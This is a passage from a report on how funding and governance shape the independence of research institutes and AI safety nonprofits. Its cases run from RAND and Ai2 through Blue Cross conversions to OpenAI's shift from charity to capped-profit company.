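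This small amount of charitable money freed RAND from a company but left it with one main client, the new US Air Force. The Air Force's contract covered a very broad subject and let RAND's staff propose most of the studies and refuse requests. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues used that freedom to show that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy much of the American bomber force at its overseas bases. Their finding contradicted the Air Force's plans, but after they presented the study to officers dozens of times, the Air Force eventually changed how it used the bases.

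RAND did worse at staying independent in its Vietnam work. In 1964 its researchers began interviewing prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south. The first team found a committed enemy that would be hard to defeat. Leon Gouré then took over the project, concentrated on the effects of air power, and reported that bombing was breaking the guerrillas' morale. The Air Force and the White House welcomed these reports. Other RAND analysts, including Konrad Kellen, read the same interviews and concluded that the enemy was not close to collapse. RAND eventually took the project away from Gouré.

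The episode fits the pattern of a funder gaining influence without giving orders, since a study of air power was easy to sell to the Air Force. RAND also partly recovered, because it employed the people who proved Gouré wrong. In October 1969, its president let six analysts, including Kellen and Daniel Ellsberg, publish a letter calling for American withdrawal within a year, even though the Pentagon still provided most of RAND's funding.

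RAND could not work without secret documents, so losing access to them was a greater threat than an embarrassing letter. In 1971 Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the war that he had copied while working at RAND. The defence secretary then ordered the Air Force to take control of RAND's secret files. A client can put pressure on a research institute by restricting this kind of access, even while its contracts continue. A frontier lab could do the same to METR by no longer sharing unreleased models.

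From the late 1960s RAND took on much more work on health, housing and other civilian subjects, which made it less dependent on the Air Force. But new funders can also raise doubts about an institute's independence. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics could now accuse it of serving a philanthropist's views.

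### One donor's fortune

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. It is the only one of the five institutes that works mainly on AI. It does not specialise in catastrophic risks, but like safety nonprofits, it competes with companies for researchers and computing power. It is also unusually open, releasing its models along with the data and code behind them so that outsiders can check and repeat the work.

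Allen died in 2018, and his estate kept funding Ai2. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of tax filings, shows that Ai2 spent $43.6 million in 2021 and $145.4 million in 2024. Donations made up at least 99 per cent of its income each year. Its net assets would have covered about two months of spending at the end of 2023 and nearly seven months a year later. Since 2023 Ai2 has filed the tax form for private foundations, which American charities often become when they have too few donors.

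Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen planned and that opened publicly in August 2025. His sister, Jody Allen, chairs the fund and sits on Ai2's board, according to Ai2's *About us*. In 2024 the board's chairman, Bill Hilf, ran Paul Allen's former holding company, and another director worked at an investment firm that had grown out of it. Ai2's *Board of Directors* also listed Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft.

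People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that in early 2026 the Fund for Science and Technology was moving from giving Ai2 a general annual budget to having it propose projects. They said the fund was expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same". Limited funds may be another reason for the change. The fund has said it will spend at least $500 million over four years on bioscience, the environment and AI together. That minimum averages $125 million a year, which is less than Ai2 alone spent in 2024.

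On 12 March Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Farhadi, Ai2's chief operating officer and two of its leading researchers. GeekWire found that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's main open language model. They made up only around 5 per cent of Ai2's staff of about 200, but they included the people who knew most about its best-known work.

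Pay alone doesn't explain the departures, since Ai2 paid Farhadi almost $2.1 million in 2024, far more than most nonprofits could offer. Microsoft could also offer billions of dollars' worth of computing power, just as Ai2's main funder was losing interest in large models. Ai2 might have coped with either change alone. Farhadi had been discussing the move with Hilf for about six months, so the new funding process may have sped up a decision that was coming anyway. GeekWire reported no connection between Peter Lee and Microsoft's hiring.

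The fund also lost its first chief executive, Lynda Stuart, who left in May 2026 after nine months of public operation, GeekWire reported. Two of its executives took charge temporarily. Peter Clark, who had been Ai2's interim chief in 2022 and 2023, was again in that role and still held it in August 2026, when Ai2 announced a partnership with Hugging Face. For part of 2026, Ai2 was applying to the fund for money while neither organization had a permanent head.

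Ai2 also has other supporters. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million over five years for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science, according to GeekWire. That averages about $30 million a year, roughly a fifth of Ai2's 2024 spending, but part of it is equipment and several universities share in the work. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI models, so it gains when more people build them. It therefore has less reason than a frontier lab to object to open models, but it would have little reason to pay for research arguing that people should train fewer models.

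Google, a newer supporter, gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits in November 2026 to develop a climate model, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). The grant covers three years, and the project extends a model that Google's researchers built. Ai2 plans to release the result openly. The research is useful, and Google seems unlikely to dislike the findings. But like the fund under its new process, Google is paying for a named project, so Ai2 now needs a funder's agreement in advance for a larger share of its research questions.

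Ai2 has kept its freedom to publish, and Clark says that open models remain fundamental to its work. In Ai2 (2026), an interview on the institute's website, he says that studying how AI models behave is a priority and complains that too much of this research is done in private. Ai2's ability to train models large enough to do this research well will depend more than before on the National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

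### Selling a claim on the results

In 1992 the Scripps Research Institute, a leading biomedical centre in California, agreed to a deal with the Swiss drug company Sandoz. Sandoz would pay $300 million over ten years from 1997 in return for the first chance to license nearly everything Scripps discovered, including discoveries that American taxpayers had paid for.

Scripps had reasons to sign. Federal grants are short and uncertain, and ten years of steady money would have let it plan as HHMI does. Its scientists would still have published their work. But a company with first refusal on almost every discovery can influence research even if it never interferes with a paper. Rival companies have little reason to fund a laboratory whose results they can't use, and managers who hope to renew the deal will tend to favour subjects the company wants.

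Ron Wyden, then a member of the House of Representatives, held hearings on the deal in 1993, and the director of the NIH criticised its terms. The NIH supplied much of Scripps's income, so Scripps could not ignore the criticism. Under this pressure, Scripps and Sandoz agreed in 1994 on a smaller deal, worth $100 million over five years, that covered less than half of the institute's discoveries. The NIH, a second funder with different interests, had acted as a check, as the Environmental Protection Agency does at the Health Effects Institute.

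Scripps later signed large agreements with other drug companies, and had trouble replacing that income when it shrank. In 2014, when Scripps had a deficit of around $20 million, its president discussed a takeover by the University of Southern California. The faculty rebelled, the talks ended and the president left. Part of the danger of company money in this case was losing it after Scripps had built up a staff it could not otherwise afford.

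### Features and outcomes

No arrangement worked every time, and several of the same features turn up in successes and failures.

| Feature | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | The Institute for Advanced Study kept Oppenheimer | Inflation wiped out the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's capital |
| Long funding for people instead of projects | HHMI investigators tried more new subjects | HHMI still dropped its teaching programme in 2025 |
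| Scientists choose the questions | Max Planck directors set their own subjects | Hage lost his post over public statements |
| One client with a broad contract | RAND's study of bomber bases | RAND's early reports on Viet Cong morale |
| One donor with a general budget | Ai2 grew quickly and published everything | The budget changed after the donor's death |
| A second funder with different interests | The NIH helped to shrink the Sandoz deal | Nvidia and the National Science Foundation did not keep Ai2's model builders |
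| An outside authority that can step in | A Delaware court gave HHMI a new board | The Nazi government used its authority to remove scientists |

The time between a funder's change of mind and the last payment seems to matter a great deal. Scripps could renegotiate with Sandoz three years before the first payment was due, while it still had other income. HHMI investigators who lose their appointments have had two years to find other money. Ai2's programmes were fully funded for 2026 when news of its new process came out that March, which left less than ten months of certain funding. This pattern comes from only a few cases, but it fits resource dependence theory.

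The composition of the board explains less about an institute's independence than one might expect. Trustees who elect their own successors kept Oppenheimer in 1954, but the same kind of board ended HHMI's teaching programme in 2025. Letting trustees choose their successors prevents a funder from appointing the board, but it doesn't make the trustees brave enough to resist pressure, and it leaves nobody to remove them if they all come to think alike.

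### The institutes nobody remembers

People write histories of institutes that lasted, and a feature common to those institutes may not have helped them survive. Suppose that founders set up 100 research institutes, 80 of them with endowments, and that ten survive for 50 years, eight of them endowed. Then 10 per cent of the endowed institutes survived (8 of 80), and so did 10 per cent of the others (2 of 20), so the endowment would have made no difference. To check whether endowments helped real institutes, a historian would also need a list of the institutes that closed, and those seldom leave good records.

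The US Office of Technology Assessment is one of the few research institutes that stayed independent for decades. Congress created it in 1972 to give lawmakers independent advice on science, and put six senators and six representatives on its board, split equally between the parties. It published hundreds of reports. In 1984 it angered the Pentagon with a paper that cast doubt on whether space weapons could provide a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles. It survived that dispute, but Congress was its only client and could close it with a vote. In 1995, despite the office's balanced board and strong reputation, a new majority cut its whole budget of around $20 million as part of a drive to shrink government.

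The five institutes in the first table are a poor sample for a second reason. HHMI, the Institute for Advanced Study, the Max Planck Society and RAND grew mostly when no single industry wanted to hire nearly all of their staff. A mathematician at Princeton in 1950 could move to another university for somewhat more money. RAND's analysts could go to aircraft companies or the government, and HHMI's biologists to drug companies, but few could expect to earn several times as much. The institutes could therefore expect to keep most of their people by offering freedom and a decent salary.

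Ai2 competed with industry for staff in 2026. It had a wealthy donor and paid its executives more than most charities could, but it still lost the core of its main model team within about two months. One case doesn't establish a general pattern, especially since Ai2's funding changed at the same time. But a safety nonprofit that copied HHMI's board and seven-year terms would be relying on rules that were never tested against an industry with this much money to spend on staff.

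## What has happened when charities owned companies or turned into them?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute became a major funder of science only after it sold its aircraft company. Some Danish foundations have kept their companies for generations, while many American nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s and 2000s, often transferring their value to new foundations. Both groups have records long enough to study, unlike the small AI organisations that have become companies since 2023, whose arrangements nevertheless resemble the older ones in several ways.

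### Companies that belong to foundations

A Danish industrial foundation runs companies for profit and gives the surplus to science and other public causes, as Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* explains. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which sells insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Through a holding company, the foundation owns about 28 per cent of the capital but has about 77 per cent of the votes, because its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares.

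Suppose a foundation owns a fraction c of a company, all of it in shares with k votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The foundation's share of the votes is

v = kc / (kc + 1 − c)

Because its shares carry ten votes each, the foundation keeps a majority of the votes as long as it owns more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9 per cent. The company can therefore raise a lot of money from investors without giving them control.

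The Novo Nordisk Foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the A shares, though it may sell B shares. Its board chooses most of its new members, and employees elect the rest. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer, has a board of five professors from the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters. A foundation can loosen its rules on selling when its company wants capital. Until 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation had to own more than half of the brewer's shares. It then changed its charter to require only a quarter of the capital and a majority of the votes, which let the company issue a large number of shares to help buy the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

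In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation that controls the company through its votes demanded a bigger overhaul of the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors left. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, became the company's chair as well. Control by a foundation doesn't necessarily restrain a company's pursuit of profit, because the foundation's own board may want better commercial results, as this one did.

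### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. Foundation-owned firms had an estimated 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other firms. They also relied less on debt, with owners' capital funding 11 percentage points more of their assets after adjustment for size, profits and industry. Their managers were less likely to leave, although that difference disappeared after a year of losses.

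The survival figures make foundation ownership look better than it is, because founders typically hand over a company some 30 years after starting it, and firms that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80 per cent of the ordinary firms had gone, but only 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. Starting at age 30 excludes the early failures, but founders may still choose foundations for companies they already expect to last.

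Other results were weaker. There was no statistically significant evidence that foundation-owned firms were less likely than family firms to close or be taken over. Foundation-owned firms averaged 0.48 on a 0-to-1 index of long-term conduct, compared with 0.46 for other firms. Among large firms, those owned by foundations scored lower on the investment part of the index.

The study is also limited as a guide for AI labs. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations whose business was secondary to their charitable work, so their results show how well companies last but give little evidence of how well a charity's mission does. They think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth, which few frontier labs could do. They also note that American law heavily penalises foundations that control 20 per cent or more of a business, so the arrangement is hard to copy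 in the United States, where most of these labs are. Some research in this field is also funded by an interested party. Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project, funded by the foundation, that will study companies like Carlsberg.

### The price of Blue Cross of California

From the 1930s, American states allowed Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers to operate as tax-exempt nonprofits. In return, these insurers were supposed to cover people whom others would not take at a reasonable price.

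By the early 1990s Blue Cross of California wanted capital to compete with commercial insurers. It moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and in January 1993 sold 19.6 per cent of it to the public for $517 million. The shares Blue Cross kept were to carry ten votes each, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). By the formula above, that would give it nearly 98 per cent of the votes, so its control of WellPoint at first resembled that of a Danish foundation with an unusually large stake in its company.

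California required a nonprofit that became a for-profit company to give charities, over time, as much as the company was worth. The Los Angeles Times (1993) counted about 25 companies that had converted and used the proceeds to set up foundations. But Blue Cross itself was still legally a nonprofit, and state regulators first approved its restructuring without any formal transfer to charity. Its offers then rose as the pressure grew:

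| Date | What Blue Cross offered to charity | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $100 million over 20 years | $49 million as a lump sum, at 8 per cent interest |
| Early May 1994 | 22.5 per cent of its WellPoint stake | $480 million at the flotation price |
| Late May 1994 | $100 million to health charities that year | $100 million |
| Later | Nearly all its assets | $2.2 billion in WellPoint shares |
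| 1996 | All its assets | $3.2 billion |

The flotation had shown how low the first offer was. Selling 19.6 per cent of WellPoint raised $517 million, which implied that Blue Cross's remaining stake was worth about $2.1 billion. Legislators and consumer groups said the deal undervalued the tax breaks Blue Cross had received. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Gary Mendoza, who headed the state's Department of Corporations, objected in a letter to the directors in May 1994. Two weeks later the same newspaper (1994) described the $100 million in gifts as a response to his department's pressure.

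Even the market price was open to dispute. The Los Angeles Times article *Letter Fuels Rumors of Buyer Interest in Blue Cross Assets* reports that the consumer group Consumers Union and some legislators doubted that Blue Cross's plan put the highest possible value on its assets. A share price reflects what investors will pay for a small stake, and a buyer of the whole company may pay more.

The regulator hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on the purpose and structure of the foundations that would receive the money, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004). Two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received cash and shares. Executive search firms helped find the Endowment's board members, which made it less likely that the insurer's managers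 would appoint their friends. WellPoint planned to pay its shareholders $10 a share, or about $800 million on Blue Cross's 80 million shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996).

The foundations got the company's value but little control over it. The national Blue Cross Blue Shield Association owned the brand and wanted the converted company to be independent of any large shareholder. Under the *Voting Trust Agreement* (Law Insider), the shareholder had to put its shares above a set limit into a trust. Novo Nordisk's foundation has most of the votes with a minority of the capital, whereas the California HealthCare Foundation started with most of the capital and restrictions on its votes. It soon began to sell its shares. One planned sale, worth about $470 million, would still leave the foundation with 33 per cent of the company (Los Angeles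 Times, *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock*, 1998). Selling also made its future grants less dependent on WellPoint's share price.

Other states had more trouble getting a good price. In Colorado, the insurer Anthem had negotiated a right to half the gain if the local Blue Cross plan accepted a higher rival bid. WellPoint withdrew a $266 million offer when the plan would not say whether it would enforce terms like these, and Anthem bought the plan for $155 million. In Connecticut, the attorney general stood aside from the question of charitable assets because the local plan had helped his office with its lawsuit against tobacco companies. A specially appointed lawyer, the state comptroller and advocacy groups had to sue before Anthem agreed to put about $41 million into a foundation. Delaware's regulators took a precaution that a small AI nonprofit could copy. When the state's plan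 joined a larger group, a hearing officer recommended recording the plan's value at the time, so that the state could claim the charitable assets if the plan ever converted.

### Saving the money and saving the mission

In California, the money stayed in charity. A few years after the conversion, the two foundations had more than $4 billion and had given away over $600 million, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. The Endowment still has more than $3 billion, and California Health Care Foundation's *30 years of impact* describes three decades of work for people on low incomes.

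The old mission of insuring people no other insurer wanted is harder to trace. *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?* (Lieber, 2017) compared the 16 states where Blue Cross plans converted with other states, before and after the conversions. Five years after a conversion, the share of working-age adults with health insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or about a million people across those states. States where regulators had rejected a conversion saw no similar rise, so the increase probably wasn't due to general trends in places where insurers wanted to convert.

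But coverage rose only among healthy people without disabilities, and only in markets without community rating (rules that limit how much more insurers can charge sick customers). Lieber concludes that the converted plans probably became choosier about whom they insured, and that high-risk customers may have been left worse off. If so, for most people the conversions achieved what their supporters promised, but they weakened the mission that had justified the tax breaks.

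Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied conversions in 11 states and found that both the converted plan and its rivals raised premiums where the plan had a large share of the market. An earlier version of the study, quoted by the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, put the increase at roughly 13 per cent in those markets and close to zero elsewhere. More people in those markets also joined Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, perhaps because some families had lost private insurance. That explanation doesn't fit easily with Lieber's finding that private coverage grew.

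Hall and Conover (2003) concluded that conversions had so far not seriously harmed statewide access to care or its affordability, and that their most visible effect was tougher bargaining with doctors and hospitals. Later scandals are also hard to blame on conversion. California fined Blue Cross $1 million for illegally cancelling sick customers' policies, but *Blue Cross cancellations called illegal* (Los Angeles Times) notes that the practices appeared to be common across the industry.

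A safety nonprofit that converted into a company could have the same problem even if it got a fair price. Its equivalent of the high-risk customer is research that no company will pay for, or that the companies funding research would rather not see. A foundation could use the proceeds to fund such work elsewhere, but the best people to do it might all work for the new company.

### Ought, Apollo and Luthien

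Ought was a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people answer hard questions. It built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers, and spun it off as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2023. Ought (2023) said the change would let Elicit raise money and grow. Three directors with no financial interest in the new company decided to sell Ought's intellectual property to it, with help from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. According to Elicit, most of Ought's staff moved to the new company, which raised $9 million and already had more than 200,000 monthly users.

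Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it may resume work if Elicit makes money for its investors. The two organisations share a stated mission, but in its announcement Ought mentioned no right to appoint Elicit's directors or to stop Elicit from changing its purpose. Ought therefore stands to gain from Elicit's profits but, judging by the announcement, has no way to hold the company to its mission.

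Apollo Research began inside a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal status to a project. In its January 2026 announcement, Apollo gave two main reasons for becoming a public benefit corporation: demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet, and it needed investors' money to build safety products. Since 2023, it had told its charitable funders that it might make this change. An outside firm valued the intellectual property, and the new company paid the nonprofit the assessed price. Apollo had not yet decided the nonprofit's future but planned to spend the nonprofit's remaining money on the original mission.

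Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly criticised that company. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him. On a board of six, the other four could outvote both mission directors. Mission directors could still warn the public or resign in protest, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust, but the announcement mentions no veto.

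Luthien, a start-up that works on AI coding agents, said in 2026 that it was converting from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation (PBC). It had a place in a start-up programme that admitted only for-profits, and was still waiting for tax officials to let donors deduct their gifts. It also complained that "grant cycles move slower than the market". Luthien said it had dealt with each donor individually. It had no intellectual property to transfer, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the new company.

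Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a director who would protect the mission, but the founders have put off choosing one and set no deadline. The founders hold shares with seven votes each, which they describe as protection for the mission. They would keep a majority of the votes until their stake fell to one-eighth of the company. Novo Nordisk's foundation has a similar voting advantage, but its statutes forbid it to sell its A shares, and no individual gets rich if it does well. Luthien's founders have signed pledges to the mission, but they would gain personally from a sale.

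The reasons Ought, Apollo and Luthien gave deserve to be taken seriously. Grants can be slow, and a tool that companies use every day might prevent more harm than another paper. None of the three cited pay in its announcement. Growth could make Apollo more dependent on frontier labs, though Apollo expects philanthropy to keep funding some of its research and its governance work. One of its new investors, Macroscopic, is also a large funder of AI safety, so investment and philanthropic money may not always come from different people.

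Valuing these organisations fairly is also harder than valuing Blue Cross. WellPoint had a share price and rival buyers, while a small research group has a few tools and its staff's knowledge, which the charity doesn't own. An honest valuer could put a low price on the intellectual property, and the charity could still lose nearly everything that made it useful. The charity's return also depends on whether it is paid in cash or shares. If a new company pays $2 million in cash for research tools and is later worth $200 million, the charity still has $2 million. A 10 per cent stake would be worth $20 million if later investors had not diluted it, but nothing if the company had failed.

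### When researchers start a rival mission

A charity's staff can also take its knowledge to a new company without a sale. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch AI co-founder who had answered for its secret contract with OpenAI, announced Mechanize, a company he co-founded with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize aims to enable the automation of all work. Its website called the potential market "absurdly large", citing about $60 trillion a year in wages worldwide.

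Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes another critic, who took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been "directly feeding into frontier capability work". Besiroglu answered worries about jobs by arguing that automation would produce enormous growth, that wages could rise for work AI can't do, and that people also have other income, such as dividends and welfare. Epoch did not immediately comment.

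The launch of Mechanize doesn't prove that its founders had chosen Epoch's research to suit a business, since Epoch's forecasts and data are useful to both regulators and companies. But Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about another month after the announcement, and during that time a nonprofit would need to know which projects they could still access. According to Tech Edition (2025), Mechanize's investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. Mechanize's stated aims didn't tie it to Epoch's mission, and charity law could do little about that because the researchers were free to resign and use what they knew.

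### The Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, while he had a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up. The center's lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to undergo outside audits. In July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan and that its safety tools seemed likely to produce the kind of data those audits would need. If the bill passed, he might profit from a law that his charity had promoted.

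Six days later Gray Swan (2024) replied that it had no position on the bill, would not become a compliance auditor and did not design its products to meet the bill's requirements. Hendrycks gave up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which defended him, valued the AI company equity he gave away at about $20 million and took the decision as evidence of his integrity.

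Giving up the shares removed his financial interest in a way outsiders could easily understand. It would have been more convincing if he had done it before the lobbying began, rather than after critics raised the matter. His unpaid role still gave him a reason to want the company to do well, though a much weaker one. California's governor vetoed the bill that September (Fortune, 2024), so nobody found out whether it would have brought Gray Swan any customers.

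## How did OpenAI move from a charity to a company with investors?

OpenAI changed in much the same way as Apollo and Luthien, but over ten years and with hundreds of billions of dollars involved. A lawsuit made the founders' emails and private notes public, so the change is unusually well documented. Parts of OpenAI's history fit the theories of unplanned drift, but the founders were already arguing about investors less than two years after they started it, so some of the change was deliberate.

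### The promises of 2015

OpenAI's founders said in their founding announcement of 11 December 2015 that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (reprinted in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). Backers including Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel committed $1 billion (Fortune, 2015). The founders also promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to share their work (The Next Web, *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*).

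OpenAI initially expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money it had been pledged over the next few years (quoted in Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). Most of that money never arrived. OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130.5 million, including roughly $38 million from Musk.

OpenAI began to retreat from its promise of openness before it had investors. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer to working, and Musk agreed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing the "competitive landscape" as well as safety. A charity could also have worried about misuse, but OpenAI worried about competitors because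 it had a business to protect.

### The quarrel over money and control

By 2017 the founders believed that progress would depend on enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its budget, while Google's DeepMind had expenses of about $442 million. The founders began to discuss creating a for-profit company that could raise more money.

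OpenAI's founders couldn't agree on who would run a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, warned him by email that this could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his work at Tesla (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*).

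The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) summarises what both sides later told a jury. Musk said he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and refused him a fair share of it. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman said that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. In both accounts, Musk was willing to consider a for-profit company.

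OpenAI turned to commercial money when donations fell short, roughly as Burton Weisbrod's model of charities that start selling goods or services would predict. Musk had supplied more than a quarter of all the donations OpenAI would ever report, and he had used that money as leverage. Investors offered a way to buy computers and escape a domineering donor.

### The company with a profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the charity's control. In a statement quoted by TechCrunch, OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. Investors and employees could make money only up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the charity.

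For the first round of investors, that limit was 100 times what they put in. If an investment of I has a cap of c times, and the investor's share of the profits eventually comes to R, then

charity's share = R − cI, or zero if R is less than cI

Suppose an investor put in $10 million, which set the cap at $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get the other $500 million. If the share came to $900 million, the charity would get nothing from that investment.

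Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". If the cap were eight times the investment, the same $10 million could return at most $80 million.

A cap this high limits returns only if the company is extremely successful. According to a comment on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans*, if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, the first investors would have reached their cap by the time it was worth $300 billion. That calculation leaves out dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares and each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. If later funding rounds had halved those investors' stake, their money would have grown only 50 times, half the cap.

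OpenAI also set rules to limit conflicts of interest on the charity's board. When it announced the structure, it said that only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company at one time, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100-times cap did not apply to it. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing would pay for the mission, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against it. He didn't say how OpenAI would judge whether a licence went against the mission, or who would decide.

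OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft then grew quickly. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider and obtained rights to use its models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and within weeks had a mass-market product to run. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more. By then Microsoft met Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions for power over another organisation: OpenAI could not operate without computing power, Microsoft decided how much to supply, and few other companies could have supplied as much.

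### Five days in November 2023

On paper, the charity's board had almost complete control of the company. It could dismiss the chief executive, and its legal duty was to the mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. The company told investors in its documents to think of their money as something like a donation.

On 17 November 2023 the board used that power. Four of its six members, Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave almost no details.

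By the following Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

Two things made the staff's threat to leave believable. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the deal looked unlikely to survive Altman's removal. Microsoft had also offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and one of its executives said it would match their pay, so employees could have left without giving up their income and carried on with much the same work. The board would then have controlled a company with few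 staff, and Microsoft would have had the people, computers and model licence it needed to continue OpenAI's work.

The board could still have refused. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. But the same research would probably have continued at Microsoft without a charity overseeing it, so it is hard to say that refusing would have served the public better.

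Besides the money at stake, many of the staff rebelled because they admired Altman, and the board had given them little reason to change their minds. Even senior people who shared the directors' concerns wanted him back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of the rebellion, testified in 2026 that Altman had been deceptive with senior leaders and had sown distrust among them, but that she had still wanted him to continue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. With a better explanation, the board might have kept more of the staff on its side, but it would still have faced the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

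Robert Michels expected officials to protect an organisation that paid their salaries. At OpenAI the pressure came from ordinary staff as much as from leaders, and shares gave them far more to protect than a salary. Philip Selznick's distinction between formal and informal power also applies, because Microsoft influenced the outcome without a seat on the board. It received a non-voting seat after Altman's return and gave it up in July 2024.

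Fear of losing their shares could also keep employees quiet after they left. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised. OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements, and some of them soon became its most effective opponents.

### The plan to end the charity's control

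On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The charity would give up control, receive shares, and spend the proceeds on work in health care, education and science. Recent investors had made some of their money conditional on a restructuring. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion.

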